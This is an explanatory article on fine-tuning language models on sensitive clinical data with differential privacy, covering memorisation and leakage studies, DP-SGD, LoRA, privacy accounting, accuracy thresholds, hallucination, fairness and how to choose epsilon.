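# Large private models or small unprotected ones: choosing how to fine-tune on sensitive data

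## The choice and the concepts behind it

Fine-tuning trains a general-purpose language model further on examples of one task. Organisations often want to use data about people, such as medical notes or customer messages, but the model can later reproduce parts of that data. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data, or one record, can change the output of training. It reduces the risk of leaks but usually makes the model less accurate. NIST, the US standards agency, calls DP a relatively mature technology, already in use at large technology companies and the US Census Bureau, and has published guidelines for evaluating vendors' claims about it.

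Consider a hospital that wants a model to read discharge summaries (the notes that doctors write when a patient leaves) and assign diagnostic codes to them. It holds tens of thousands of old summaries with the right codes attached. Its options are roughly these:

- Train a small model on the notes under DP with a strong guarantee. The model is cheap to run and may be too inaccurate to use.
- Fine-tune a large pretrained model under DP. A larger model starts out with more general knowledge, but it needs more hardware, possibly someone else's.
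- Fine-tune a small model with a weak DP guarantee or none, and rely on other safeguards to keep the notes from leaking.
- Use a public model that never trains on the notes. Its weights then hold nothing from them, though it may code badly.

In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) compared several such options on intensive-care discharge summaries. Each option produced a classifier with one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

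### What "small" and "large" mean

Parameter counts in published privacy experiments vary widely. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. Dufour and Duncan used models with one billion and three billion. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, cited as a small example a language model of about 25 million parameters, built to run on users' devices.

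For the hospital, the useful distinction is between models it can run on machines it controls and models it can't. Dufour and Duncan's one-billion-parameter model needed 4.4 GB of graphics memory to run and the three-billion one 8.5 GB, so a single graphics card can handle either. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, takes up 350 GB, according to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). A hospital that cannot host its chosen model has to send notes to a company that can. DP does not keep the notes from that company because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, it limits what people can learn from the trained model, not who sees the data during training and use.

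### How a fine-tuned model leaks

Training raises the probability that a model gives to the text in its training examples. In the usual form of fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with a target response. The loss (the error that training reduces) is the sum of −log p(token | input, earlier tokens) over the target's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model can predict many tokens from grammar or medical knowledge, but not those in a patient's phone number. Unless the input contains the number, the model can lower its loss on those tokens only by memorizing them.

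In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect at OpenAI. They fine-tuned models to rewrite emails and put a four-digit code in some of the target responses. When the input also contained the code, the models learned to copy it and barely memorised it, even though training directly rewarded them for producing it. A few repetitions could be enough for strong memorisation when the code was hidden from the input.

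Repetition matters too, and medical records contain a lot of it because clinicians copy text from one note into the next. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model without DP on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients. They then prompted it with details an appointment reminder might contain, such as the patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the provider and the practice. In 95.9% of its responses, the model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens word for word from that patient's notes, drawing on an average of 2.81 different notes. When it disclosed an abortion or an HIV diagnosis, it was right at least 98% of the time, in a test group where about half the patients had the diagnosis.

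Those figures come from a severe test. The researchers chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, left their names in, and made three training passes over the notes. About 36% of the copied tokens were template text such as "negative for chest pain". The study is good evidence that such leaks can happen, but a poor guide to how often they would happen elsewhere.

Removing names from the notes before fine-tuning helps, but it leaves other sensitive information behind. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale and found 3,192 pieces of protected health information in its outputs. Most were dates and ages; 901 were names. They also read 200 of the outputs that overlapped with the source notes and found 30 identifiers that their automatic detection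 tool had missed. Another 98 details were sensitive but fell outside the standard definition of protected information, such as family relationships and histories of substance use. A tool that misses identifiers in outputs will presumably miss some in training notes too. De-identification "carries no formal guarantee", according to *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a review of medical models.

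Researchers measure leakage in two main ways. Membership inference is an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Its usual score is the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. If a model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. Extraction is the recovery of training text from the model's outputs. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) stresses that membership inference can succeed where extraction fails, because a model may respond to a training record in a recognisably different way and still never produce the phone number in it.

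Auditors often measure either by planting canaries, made-up or chosen records placed in the training data to see how much the model leaks. Noor and colleagues took records that contained an email address or phone number and cut the text off just before it. They put 800 such values into the fine-tuning data between one and 50 times each, kept 1,000 similar ones out for comparison, and counted an extraction whenever the model produced the missing value from the preceding text.

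Exposure is a finer measure that detects traces of memorization too weak for extraction. The auditor ranks the true secret among all candidates by the likelihood the model assigns to each, then computes log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank). For a four-digit code, which has 10,000 candidates, the maximum is about 13.3, reached when the true code ranks first.

The result of a canary test can depend on how often the other canaries appear. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canaries appearing only twice in training showed clear exposure when others in the same run appeared up to 64 times. When every canary appeared twice, exposure fell to the baseline. An auditor who had run only the second test would have called two repetitions safe. This is one reason to want a guarantee that does not depend on the choice of test.

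### The definition of differential privacy

DP began with databases. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, use a table of hospital admissions as their example: an analyst asks for the average bill, and the answer should barely change if one patient's row disappears. For a model, the "answer" is the set of trained weights. A training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

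Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

D is the hospital's collection of notes, and D′ is the same collection with one record added or removed. A is the whole training procedure, which makes random choices, so the definition compares probabilities. S can be any outcome someone might worry about, such as "the trained model completes this patient's name with her diagnosis". The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

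The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities can differ. Suppose that one training run in a hundred would produce the worrying outcome without the patient's note. With the note included and ε = 1, the chance can rise to at most about 2.7 in a hundred plus δ, because e¹ is about 2.7. At ε = 0, no patient's note makes any difference, so the model learns nothing from the data. An ε of at most 1 counts as strong protection, up to 10 as moderate and above 10 as weak, though papers draw these lines differently.

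The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding the ε bound. In the worst case, a procedure could expose each record outright with probability δ, or δ × n records on average in a dataset of n. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ well below 1/n, which is 0.00002 for 50,000 notes. Ponomareva and colleagues add that when the common noise-based methods exceed the bound, a somewhat looser bound still holds, so they do not expose records outright.

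The privacy unit is what counts as "one record". It may be a text sequence, a single note, or everything one patient contributed. The same ε protects a patient with 20 notes much less if the unit is a note than if it is everything the patient contributed.

DP limits only what a model reveals because a record was in its training data. If a model learns from thousands of patients that a certain medication usually goes with a certain illness, it can predict the illness of someone whose notes weren't in the training data, and DP permits that. Ronaghi and colleagues made the same distinction in an experiment that compared patients in the training data with matched patients outside it. The model recovered diagnoses about equally badly for both groups when given only public facts such as age and occupation, but did far better on the patients it had trained on when given appointment details. DP bounds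 this kind of gap between the groups.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD, the algorithm Abadi, McMahan and colleagues present in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), provides such a guarantee by adding noise during training. They explain that adding noise to a neural network's finished weights fails because nobody has a tight bound on how far one record can move those weights, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

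Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes parameter updates from gradients. A gradient is a list with one number per trained parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter moved. In the DP-SGD step below, θ denotes the current parameters, N the number of records and B the intended batch size.

1. Sample a batch, picking each record independently with probability q = B/N.
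2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each record i in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to norm C: replace gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add random Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, with standard deviation σC.
6. Divide by B to get a noisy average.
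7. Update the parameters by moving them against this average: θ ← θ − η × (noisy average), where η is the learning rate.

Clipping makes the proof possible because, once no gradient is longer than C, removing one record from the batch changes the sum by at most C, and noise proportional to C can mask that change. Clipping the average would not work, since one extreme record could still dominate it. The guarantee depends on the noise multiplier σ, while the quality of learning depends more on the noise left after the division in step 6. With C = 1, σ = 1 and a batch of 1,000, that noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 per coordinate.

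Ordinary training software computes one combined gradient for a whole batch, which is fast. DP-SGD requires a separate gradient for each example, and Ponomareva and colleagues identify computing these as its slowest part.

### Composition and post-processing

A training run repeats this step thousands of times, revealing a little more information about the notes each time. Composition is the rule for adding up what is revealed. In its simplest form, the joint ε and δ for several procedures run on the same data are at most the sums of their individual values. This is why people often talk about a "privacy budget" that each step partly uses up.

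Adding the privacy losses from each step greatly overstates the total, though. Any given note is absent from most batches, and the random losses at different steps rarely all reach their worst values together. A calculation called a privacy accountant uses both facts to give a tighter bound. Abadi and colleagues give an example in which each batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 0.00001 and training lasts 10,000 steps. The best earlier theorem gives a total of ε ≈ 9.34, while their accountant gives 1.26 for the same training and model because its proof is tighter. A reported ε is an upper bound, and values from two papers are comparable only if the papers used comparable accounting methods.

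Privacy loss also adds up across training runs. If the hospital trains two models on the same notes, both draw on one privacy budget. For this reason, Dufour and Duncan gave each of two models half of ε in one of their pipelines. Trying many learning rates on the private notes also uses some of the budget.

Anything computed from a DP output without further use of the private data keeps the same guarantee, a property called post-processing. The hospital can therefore publish the weights or answer unlimited queries without weakening the guarantee, however much computing power an attacker has. It can also use a large private model to write artificial notes and train a small model on them with no further loss of privacy. DP-SGD relies on this property, because every update computed from private gradients is also private. The guarantee does not cover notes that staff later type into the finished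 model, and an output that summarises a patient's record is as sensitive as the record.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Pretraining teaches a model general abilities from broad, usually public text. Fine-tuning then adapts it with the sensitive data. This division suits DP because the hospital's model can learn much of what it needs, including grammar and a good deal of medical vocabulary, from public sources without using any of the privacy budget. Only fine-tuning requires the notes, so only fine-tuning has to use DP-SGD. The guarantee then covers only the notes and doesn't protect people whose details appear in the pretraining text.

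Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method from Hu and colleagues at Microsoft. It leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. Most of a language model consists of large matrices of weights. For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

W = W₀ + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. (B here is a matrix, unrelated to the batch size.) Only A and B change during training. A matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 holds about 4.2 million numbers, while A and B at rank 4 hold 16,384 together. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model, and afterwards the product BA can simply join W₀, which leaves the finished model no slower than before.

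This approach trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and, without DP, seems to sacrifice little performance. Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million parameters for the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa-base, which then averaged 87.2 on a set of language-understanding tasks, against 86.4 with full fine-tuning. Dufour and Duncan trained about 0.53 million for their one-billion-parameter models.

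Combining LoRA with DP-SGD requires no new theory. The procedure in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes per-example gradients for A and B only, clips each pair jointly and adds noise. Training only A and B cuts the number of parameters under DP by two orders of magnitude. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) had already tested LoRA and similar methods under DP. The fixed weights never depend on the notes, so the combined model has the same privacy guarantee as A and B. LoRA without the clipping and noise has no such guarantee.

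### Why accuracy and privacy pull against each other

DP-SGD differs from ordinary training in two ways, and both discard information. It shrinks, or clips, the largest gradients, which tend to come from the examples the model currently gets most wrong. It then adds noise to the gradient of every trained parameter, whether or not the batch carried any useful signal about that parameter. A small model has less prior knowledge to make up for the lost information.

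A smaller ε needs more noise. Abadi and colleagues proved that a σ proportional to q√(T log(1/δ))/ε is enough for T steps, so halving ε roughly doubles the noise, all else equal. The hospital can compensate by training for fewer steps, which uses less of the privacy budget but leaves the model less time to learn. Larger batches reduce the noise in the average, but they raise q and require more computation. More notes would lower q without these drawbacks, because the same batch would be a smaller share of the data, but the hospital can't increase its number of past patients.

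How much this harms the model depends on what it has to learn. When a condition appears in thousands of notes, their gradients point in similar directions and add up, while the noise stays the same size. If a condition appears in only three notes, the model would have to depend heavily on those three records to learn its code from the hospital's data, and DP limits that dependence.

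## Setting the accuracy the model must reach

DP researchers usually fix ε first and then report the model's accuracy, but organisations often have to start with the accuracy they need. Ligett, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy First*, point out that when a product has a hard accuracy requirement, the analyst wants the smallest ε that meets it. The accuracy threshold is the lowest task performance at which a model is worth deploying. The hospital should write it down before training anything, because once a private model exists, people will be tempted to call its score good enough.

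### The cost of errors and the current system

A simple cost calculation gives a first estimate of the accuracy needed. Suppose a clerk codes a note by hand for $6, running the model costs $1 per note, and finding and correcting a wrongly coded note costs $25. If the model codes a share a of the notes correctly, each note costs 1 + 25(1 − a) dollars on average, which is less than $6 only when a is above 80%. If a wrong note costs $100 to correct, the threshold rises to 95%. Because the threshold depends so heavily on the cost of an error, the hospital should estimate that cost carefully.

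Clerks also make mistakes. If they get 4% of notes wrong and each mistake costs $25, hand coding costs $7 per note with mistakes included, and the threshold drops from 80% to 76%. To find the clerks' error rate, the hospital can have experienced coders recheck a sample of old notes, then score the model on the same sample in the same way. A published human error rate from another hospital is a poor substitute because the notes and codes are different.

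A missed diagnosis code may lose the hospital a payment, while an invented one may lead to a false bill. If one error costs much more than the other, the hospital needs a separate limit for each. It can also accept a lower score if a clerk will check the model's suggestions, provided it counts the clerk's time as a cost.

### The public baseline

The hospital could also use a model that was not trained on its notes. The score of the best such model is the public baseline. If that score passes the threshold, the hospital may not need to train on the notes. If a privately trained model scores below the public baseline, the hospital has given up some patient privacy without gaining accuracy.

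The public baseline also makes it possible to measure how much of the notes' value survives DP. The other figure required is the non-private ceiling, the score of the same model fine-tuned on the notes without DP:

surviving benefit = (private − public baseline) / (non-private ceiling − public baseline).

Suppose the public model codes 70% of notes correctly, the private model 75% and the non-private one 90%. Training on the notes adds 20 percentage points without privacy and 5 with it, so private training keeps 25% of the benefit.

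Dividing the private score by the ceiling gives 75/90, or 83%, which makes the loss look smaller than it is, because the public model reaches 78% of the ceiling without using any notes. If a new public model scores 76, the ratio stays at 83% while the surviving benefit falls to −7%. Public models improve quickly, so the hospital should measure the baseline again shortly before it decides.

*Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs* (2025) uses the same two reference points for a method that puts private examples into the prompt instead of training on them. On one summarisation task at ε = 2, a two-billion-parameter model kept almost all the benefit of the examples, scoring 8% above its result without examples and 0.3% below its result with unprotected ones.

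The formula is unreliable when the ceiling is only a point or two above the baseline, because small measurement errors then change the result a lot. Finding the ceiling takes a non-private training run, and the hospital must keep the resulting model to itself. It also shouldn't simply copy the learning rate and other settings from that run, because they can leak private information. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) warns that reusing them undermines the privacy accounting.

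Sometimes the ceiling itself is below the baseline. Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, fine-tuned small models on synthetic clinical notes and then tested them on medical questions, with three worked examples in each prompt. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen-3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters:

| Test | Untuned | Fine-tuned without DP | Fine-tuned with DP |
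|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 42.2 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Clinical Knowledge | 57.4 | 26.8 | 21.5 |
| College Biology | 61.8 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| PubMedQA | 65.8 | 55.8 | 46.2 |

The first three tests offer four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Ordinary fine-tuning had already removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, so DP could lower its scores only a little further. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the scores of GPT-2, an older and weaker model, by three to five points on those tests. With DP, GPT-2 kept about 45% of the gain on two of them, but it scored below the untuned model on College Biology and dropped from 48.2% to 32.4% on PubMedQA.

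The DP runs in this comparison were preliminary, with a nominal ε of 100, which is very weak, and no formal privacy accounting. The models were also trained on notes but tested on exam questions. The results show that fine-tuning can destroy general ability, which matters if the hospital wants a broad assistant, but they don't show how well the models handle notes.

Jawad and colleagues did test that in a separate experiment and got a different result. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on another set of clinical notes and measured its perplexity, or how badly it predicts a text, on notes outside the training data. Perplexity was 52.3 for the untuned model, 26.7 at ε = 6.37, 33.2 at ε = 0.22 and 11.9 without DP. By the formula, fine-tuning with DP kept 63% of the benefit at the larger ε and 47% at the smaller. Applying the formula to the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss that training reduces,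 gives only 45% and 31%. Because the result depends on the measure, the hospital should use the one in which it set its threshold.

### Finding the smallest ε that passes

Once the hospital has set a threshold, it could train a model at a small ε, test it, and try again with a larger ε if the model falls short. But every attempt uses the notes again, so the privacy losses add up. Suppose the hospital starts at ε = 0.5 and doubles it each time, and the task needs ε = 2.1. It will train at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, for a total of 7.5, about 3.6 times what the task needed. In *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025) put the worst case for doubling at four times the best possible budget. Adding up the attempts accounts for a factor of two, and overshooting accounts for another two. The accuracy tests also add to the privacy loss if they use private notes.

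The accuracy-first method of Ligett and colleagues makes the attempts share their noise, which avoids most of this cost. It works as follows:

1. Choose an accuracy target and a list of privacy levels, ε₁ < ε₂ < … < ε_T.
2. Compute something from the private data, such as the finished weights of a simple model, and add the small amount of noise that ε_T requires.
3. Make the version for the next smaller ε by adding more noise to that one, and continue down to ε₁.
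4. Test the noisiest version. If it fails, test the next one.
5. Stop at the first version that passes, and release it.

To an observer, the versions look like a single model from which noise is gradually removed. Seeing every version up to number t reveals no more than seeing version t alone, because the earlier versions are copies of it with extra noise. By post-processing, the total privacy loss for all of them is therefore ε_t. If each version had fresh, independent noise, the observer could average the versions and cancel some of it out, so independent attempts have a higher total privacy loss.

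A single privacy budget, ε_A, likewise covers the whole series of tests, because the algorithm adds noise once to the threshold and separately to each test result, and reveals only which version was the first to pass. The total is therefore ε_A + ε_t. The ε_A needed for reliable tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions, so the list can contain many closely spaced values of ε.

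Ligett and colleagues tried this with a linear model that predicted how popular a Twitter post would become, using 100,000 data points. At one accuracy target, their method needed an ε of about 2.3, while doubling needed about 6.2. The corresponding values of e^ε are 10 and 495. Testing the models used more of the privacy budget than producing them.

The drawback is that the final ε depends on the data and is unknown until the search stops. Ordinary DP requires ε to be fixed in advance, so Ligett and colleagues defined a weaker notion, ex-post privacy, which bounds the privacy loss for the result the algorithm produced. If no version passes, their algorithm releases the model without any noise, at an ε of infinity. The hospital should instead set a maximum ε and release nothing if every version up to it fails. The largest possible total privacy loss, including the loss from the tests, is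 then an ordinary DP guarantee.

The method suits simple models, where the noise goes into one quantity computed from the data. It doesn't work for DP-SGD, which adds noise at every step. Each gradient depends on the noise in earlier steps, so you can't remove some of the noise from a finished model. Ghazi and colleagues found an alternative that works with any private training procedure. It runs several candidates, each with its own ε, a random number of times and releases only the best result. If that result came from a run with privacy level ε_i, the total privacy loss is roughly 2ε_i, even when other runs used a larger ε. The same search can choose the learning rate and other settings with no extra privacy loss. But the experiments used linear regression, and a hospital would have to pay for many training runs of a much larger model.

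The tests should use notes that the model didn't train on. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (Räisä, Koskela and Honkela, 2025) presents a way to do this with a private validation set, whereas earlier accuracy-first methods checked accuracy on the training data. The paper applies the method to generating synthetic data and to fine-tuning an image classifier. It also proves that under one popular relaxation of ex-post privacy, an attacker could weaken the guarantee just by post-processing the output. The original 2017 definition and the new one proposed in the paper don't have this flaw. A hospital that buys such a tool should ask which definition it uses.

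Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) say in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* that many teams ignore the privacy cost of trying out different settings. Their audits measured much less leakage from tuning than the theoretical bound allows, so the practical harm of ignoring it may often be small. Still, an ε that leaves out the tuning is not a valid guarantee for the whole process.

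### False facts in fluent text

A model can meet a threshold for its average score and still fail in ways that matter. Çano and Habernal found in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) that DP tends to make generated text shorter, less grammatical and less varied. Readers can see those faults, but false statements in fluent text are harder to spot.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether DP makes hallucinations more common in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They chose GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose public training data contains nothing from after 2020. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI and 231 about science that were missing from its original training data. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens. They then gave the model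 only an article's title and had it write the text. A second language model split the result into single claims and checked each one against the real article.

The table gives the average percentage of supported claims, with the surviving benefit worked out from the formula above:

| Model | AI articles | Surviving benefit | Science articles | Surviving benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 32.9 | | 52.1 | |
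| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6 | −27% | 53.5 | 35% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 19% | 53.6 | 38% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 100% | 56.1 | 100% |

On the AI articles, the model with ε = 8 did slightly worse than the one that had never seen them, though Ramesh and colleagues say this drop could be noise. The gap between ε = 8 and no DP is better established, since it was statistically significant for both sets of articles. At ε = 16, the result for the AI articles was less clear and was not significant when the researchers compared the models topic by topic.

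The study also included a version of GPT-J fine-tuned without DP on public Wikipedia articles alone, which scored 30.3 on the AI topics. Against that weaker baseline, the ε = 8 model would appear to have kept 18% of the benefit instead of losing 27%. This is a good reason to use the best public model available as the baseline.

Automatic fact-checking is imperfect, so five computer science graduate students also judged claims from the AI articles. They found that the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the ε = 16 model's, among articles where both models had scored at least 50% on the automatic check. Perplexity would not have revealed the problem, because the DP models often had lower perplexity than the non-private one while getting more facts wrong.

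When the DP models had failed to learn a fact, they often wrote something specific and wrong. For example, both described a video game when given the title "AlphaEvolve", the name of an AI system from Google DeepMind. This is probably because DP training spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The damage was limited to new material, and the models with and without DP scored about the same on topics from GPT-J's original training data.

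Repeating a fact helps a model learn it under DP, but the model may need many repetitions. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them. This was a hard test because each pass had only about 580 examples, and DP reduces accuracy less on larger datasets.

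A model that only picks codes from a list can pick the wrong code, but a model that writes summaries can also invent facts. If the hospital wants summaries, its threshold should include a maximum rate of false statements, and people should check a sample of outputs against it.

### Rare codes and small groups

Suppose a coding model gets 90% of 950 notes about common conditions right, and 10% of 50 notes about rare ones. Its overall accuracy is 86%, which passes an 80% threshold, but it is useless for the rare conditions.

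DP-SGD makes this kind of result more likely, because clipping weakens the influence of unusual examples the most. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with a set of numbers, 60% of them near 0 and 40% near 1. The correct average is 0.4. At that estimate, 60 of every 100 numbers pull down with a strength of 0.4 each and 40 pull up with a strength of 0.6 each, so both sides total 24 and the estimate stays put. If clipping cuts every pull to the same tiny size, the 60 outweigh the 40 and the estimate falls to 0.

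This happened with adaptive clipping, a common variant that lowers the clipping limit as most gradients shrink during training. Zhao and colleagues fixed it by setting a minimum for the limit. On two image datasets, this raised accuracy for the worst-performing class by over 10 points compared with ordinary adaptive clipping, and by 5 points compared with a constant limit. One of the datasets had about 600 training images of one digit and about 6,000 of each of the others. The researchers did not test language models.

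Researchers disagree about how far better tuning can reduce the accuracy gaps between groups that DP-SGD can widen. Most of the studies Demelius and colleagues reviewed found that DP-SGD widened these gaps, and one found a similar effect in two text datasets. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues objected that earlier studies had reused settings chosen for non-private models. When they tuned the settings for DP, the gaps did not necessarily widen.

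Demelius and colleagues checked this claim with small neural networks on tables and images, mostly at ε = 5, trying up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset. Tuning for DP could balance accuracy and fairness better than reusing old settings, but it did not reliably remove the gaps. Studies disagree partly because they measure the gaps differently. De Oliveira and colleagues used AUC, which here measures how well a model ranks cases, while most earlier studies used plain accuracy. On an income-prediction dataset, DP widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC.

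The results of social bias tests can also depend on the task. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports that DP reduced stereotyping when models scored ready-made sentences, but not consistently when they wrote text or answered questions. A fairness test should therefore resemble the task the model will do.

A small gap between groups can also be misleading, because a very strong privacy guarantee may narrow it by making the model more random for everyone. The hospital is better off setting a minimum score for each important group of patients and codes, as well as the overall threshold. These minimums are hard to check for small groups. With 50 test notes, one note can change the score by 2 points, compared with 0.1 points for 1,000 notes, so a private test needs 20 times as much noise for the same ε. The hospital can test related rare codes together or leave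 those cases to its clerks.

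## Setting the privacy guarantee the data require

The hospital also needs an upper limit on ε, and should set it before training for the same reason as the accuracy threshold.

### The usual ranges of ε

The cut-offs of 1 and 10 come from Ponomareva and colleagues, who sorted guarantees for machine-learning models into three tiers in 2023:

- **ε of at most 1:** strong protection that follows directly from the definition of DP. Large models often lose a lot of accuracy at this level.
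- **ε above 1 and up to 10:** a reasonable level of protection for many applications.
- **ε above 10:** little or no formal protection. The guarantee alone is not enough evidence that the model hides individuals, so the developer may also need to attack the model as a test or remove sensitive details from the data.

They advise choosing the lowest achievable tier. The tiers apply to an ε that covers everything one person contributed, so an ε of 8 per note doesn't belong in the middle tier if each patient has many notes.

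The limit of ε = 10 comes more from common practice than from any privacy argument. Ponomareva and colleagues call it an undocumented but widely used goal, and say that complex models can stay acceptably accurate near it. They also admit that the protection is not particularly strong, because ε = 10 lets one record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of 22,026.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to generating artificial data with DP, repeats the three tiers. It is not independent support for the first guide, because several people worked on both. It is somewhat stricter, calling a guarantee above 10 "vacuous" on its own and strongly encouraging attack tests even for values between 1 and 10.

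Experts disagree about how high ε can be. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 DP specialists from ten organisations for *We Need a Standard*, and the suggested values ranged from 0.001 to 20. Five specialists considered an ε of at most 4 common or ideal. Two accepted values up to 10, and one of them said that anything higher is "basically no privacy". Another thought 20 might be acceptable for complex data, but considered anything above 1 or 2 too high for simple data. Twelve interviews can't show how common each view is, but they show that a vendor who calls ε = 8 "standard" is overstating the agreement.

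Real deployments vary just as much. Ponomareva and colleagues list a Google keyboard model with an ε of 8.9 for all the data on one device, and a Census Bureau release of demonstration data with an ε of 12.2 per person. Apple used ε values from 2 to 16, but each covered only one day of a person's data.

### What ε allows an attacker to learn

A limit is easier to choose after translating ε into an attacker's certainty. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain patient's notes were in the training data. The attacker starts with some odds that they were, studies the model, and updates those odds. Under DP, no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely with the notes as without them (ignoring δ). By Bayes' rule, therefore,

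odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before.

If the attacker starts at even odds, the odds afterwards are at most e^ε to 1, so the attacker's certainty is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). An attacker who starts out thinking that membership is unlikely ends up less certain:

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
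| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 8, the bound rules out almost nothing, even for an attacker who started with only 1% confidence. Raising ε from 1 to 2 gives up far more protection than raising it from 8 to 10, because little protection is left at 8.

The hospital can also use the formula in reverse to choose ε. To keep an attacker who starts at even odds from becoming more than p certain, it needs ε ≤ ln(p/(1 − p)). This limit is about 1.1 for a certainty of 75%, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%.

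What a record says may be more sensitive than whether it was in the training data. Neighbours may already know that a woman was in hospital, and wonder whether her notes mention HIV. An attacker trying to find out is comparing two versions of her notes, rather than data with and without them. Getting from one version to the other takes two changes, removing one and adding the other, so the factor is e^(2ε) instead of e^ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who initially considers the two versions equally likely can become up to 88% certain which one was used, compared with 73% for membership.

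For this reason, a guarantee should include a definition of what it means for two datasets to differ in one record. Under "add-or-remove", one dataset has an extra record. Under "zero-out", a blank record replaces a real one, and the same ε gives about the same protection as under "add-or-remove". Under "replace-one", a record can change into any other, so the same ε gives a guarantee about twice as strong.

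### Why real attacks usually do worse

The bound assumes an attacker who knows every other record in the training data, sees the noisy result of every training step, and only has to decide whether one record was included. In audits cited by Ponomareva and colleagues, attackers who had access to the training steps came close to the bound. When attackers saw only the finished model's predictions, even strong attacks fell well short of it. Extracting a note is harder still, because the attacker has to work out many words instead of answering one yes-or-no question. This is why even a very large ε can make extraction less successful.

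The usual practice of reporting a single ε and δ also understates the protection. An algorithm that satisfies DP with one pair of values also satisfies it with many others, such as a smaller ε with a larger δ. These limits all hold at once, and together they restrict an attacker much more than any single pair does.

Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* gives an example of DP-SGD with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. Those two values alone would allow an almost perfect membership attack, but the full calculation shows that an attacker who balances the two kinds of error would still miss about a fifth of the members and mistake about a fifth of the non-members for members.

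These error rates are consistent with the 99.97% in the table. That figure is the most certain an attacker could be about someone in the luckiest case, while the error rates describe the attacker's performance overall. Kulynych summarises the full calculation in one number, μ. The attack is at least as hard as telling which of two equally wide bell curves one random draw came from, when their centres are μ standard deviations apart. In the example, μ is 1.57. An attacker who accepts only one false accusation per 1,000 non-members could then identify about 6% of members, but about 98% of the accusations would be right if half the candidates were members. A few patients can therefore face a serious risk even when the attacker's average success rate is low.

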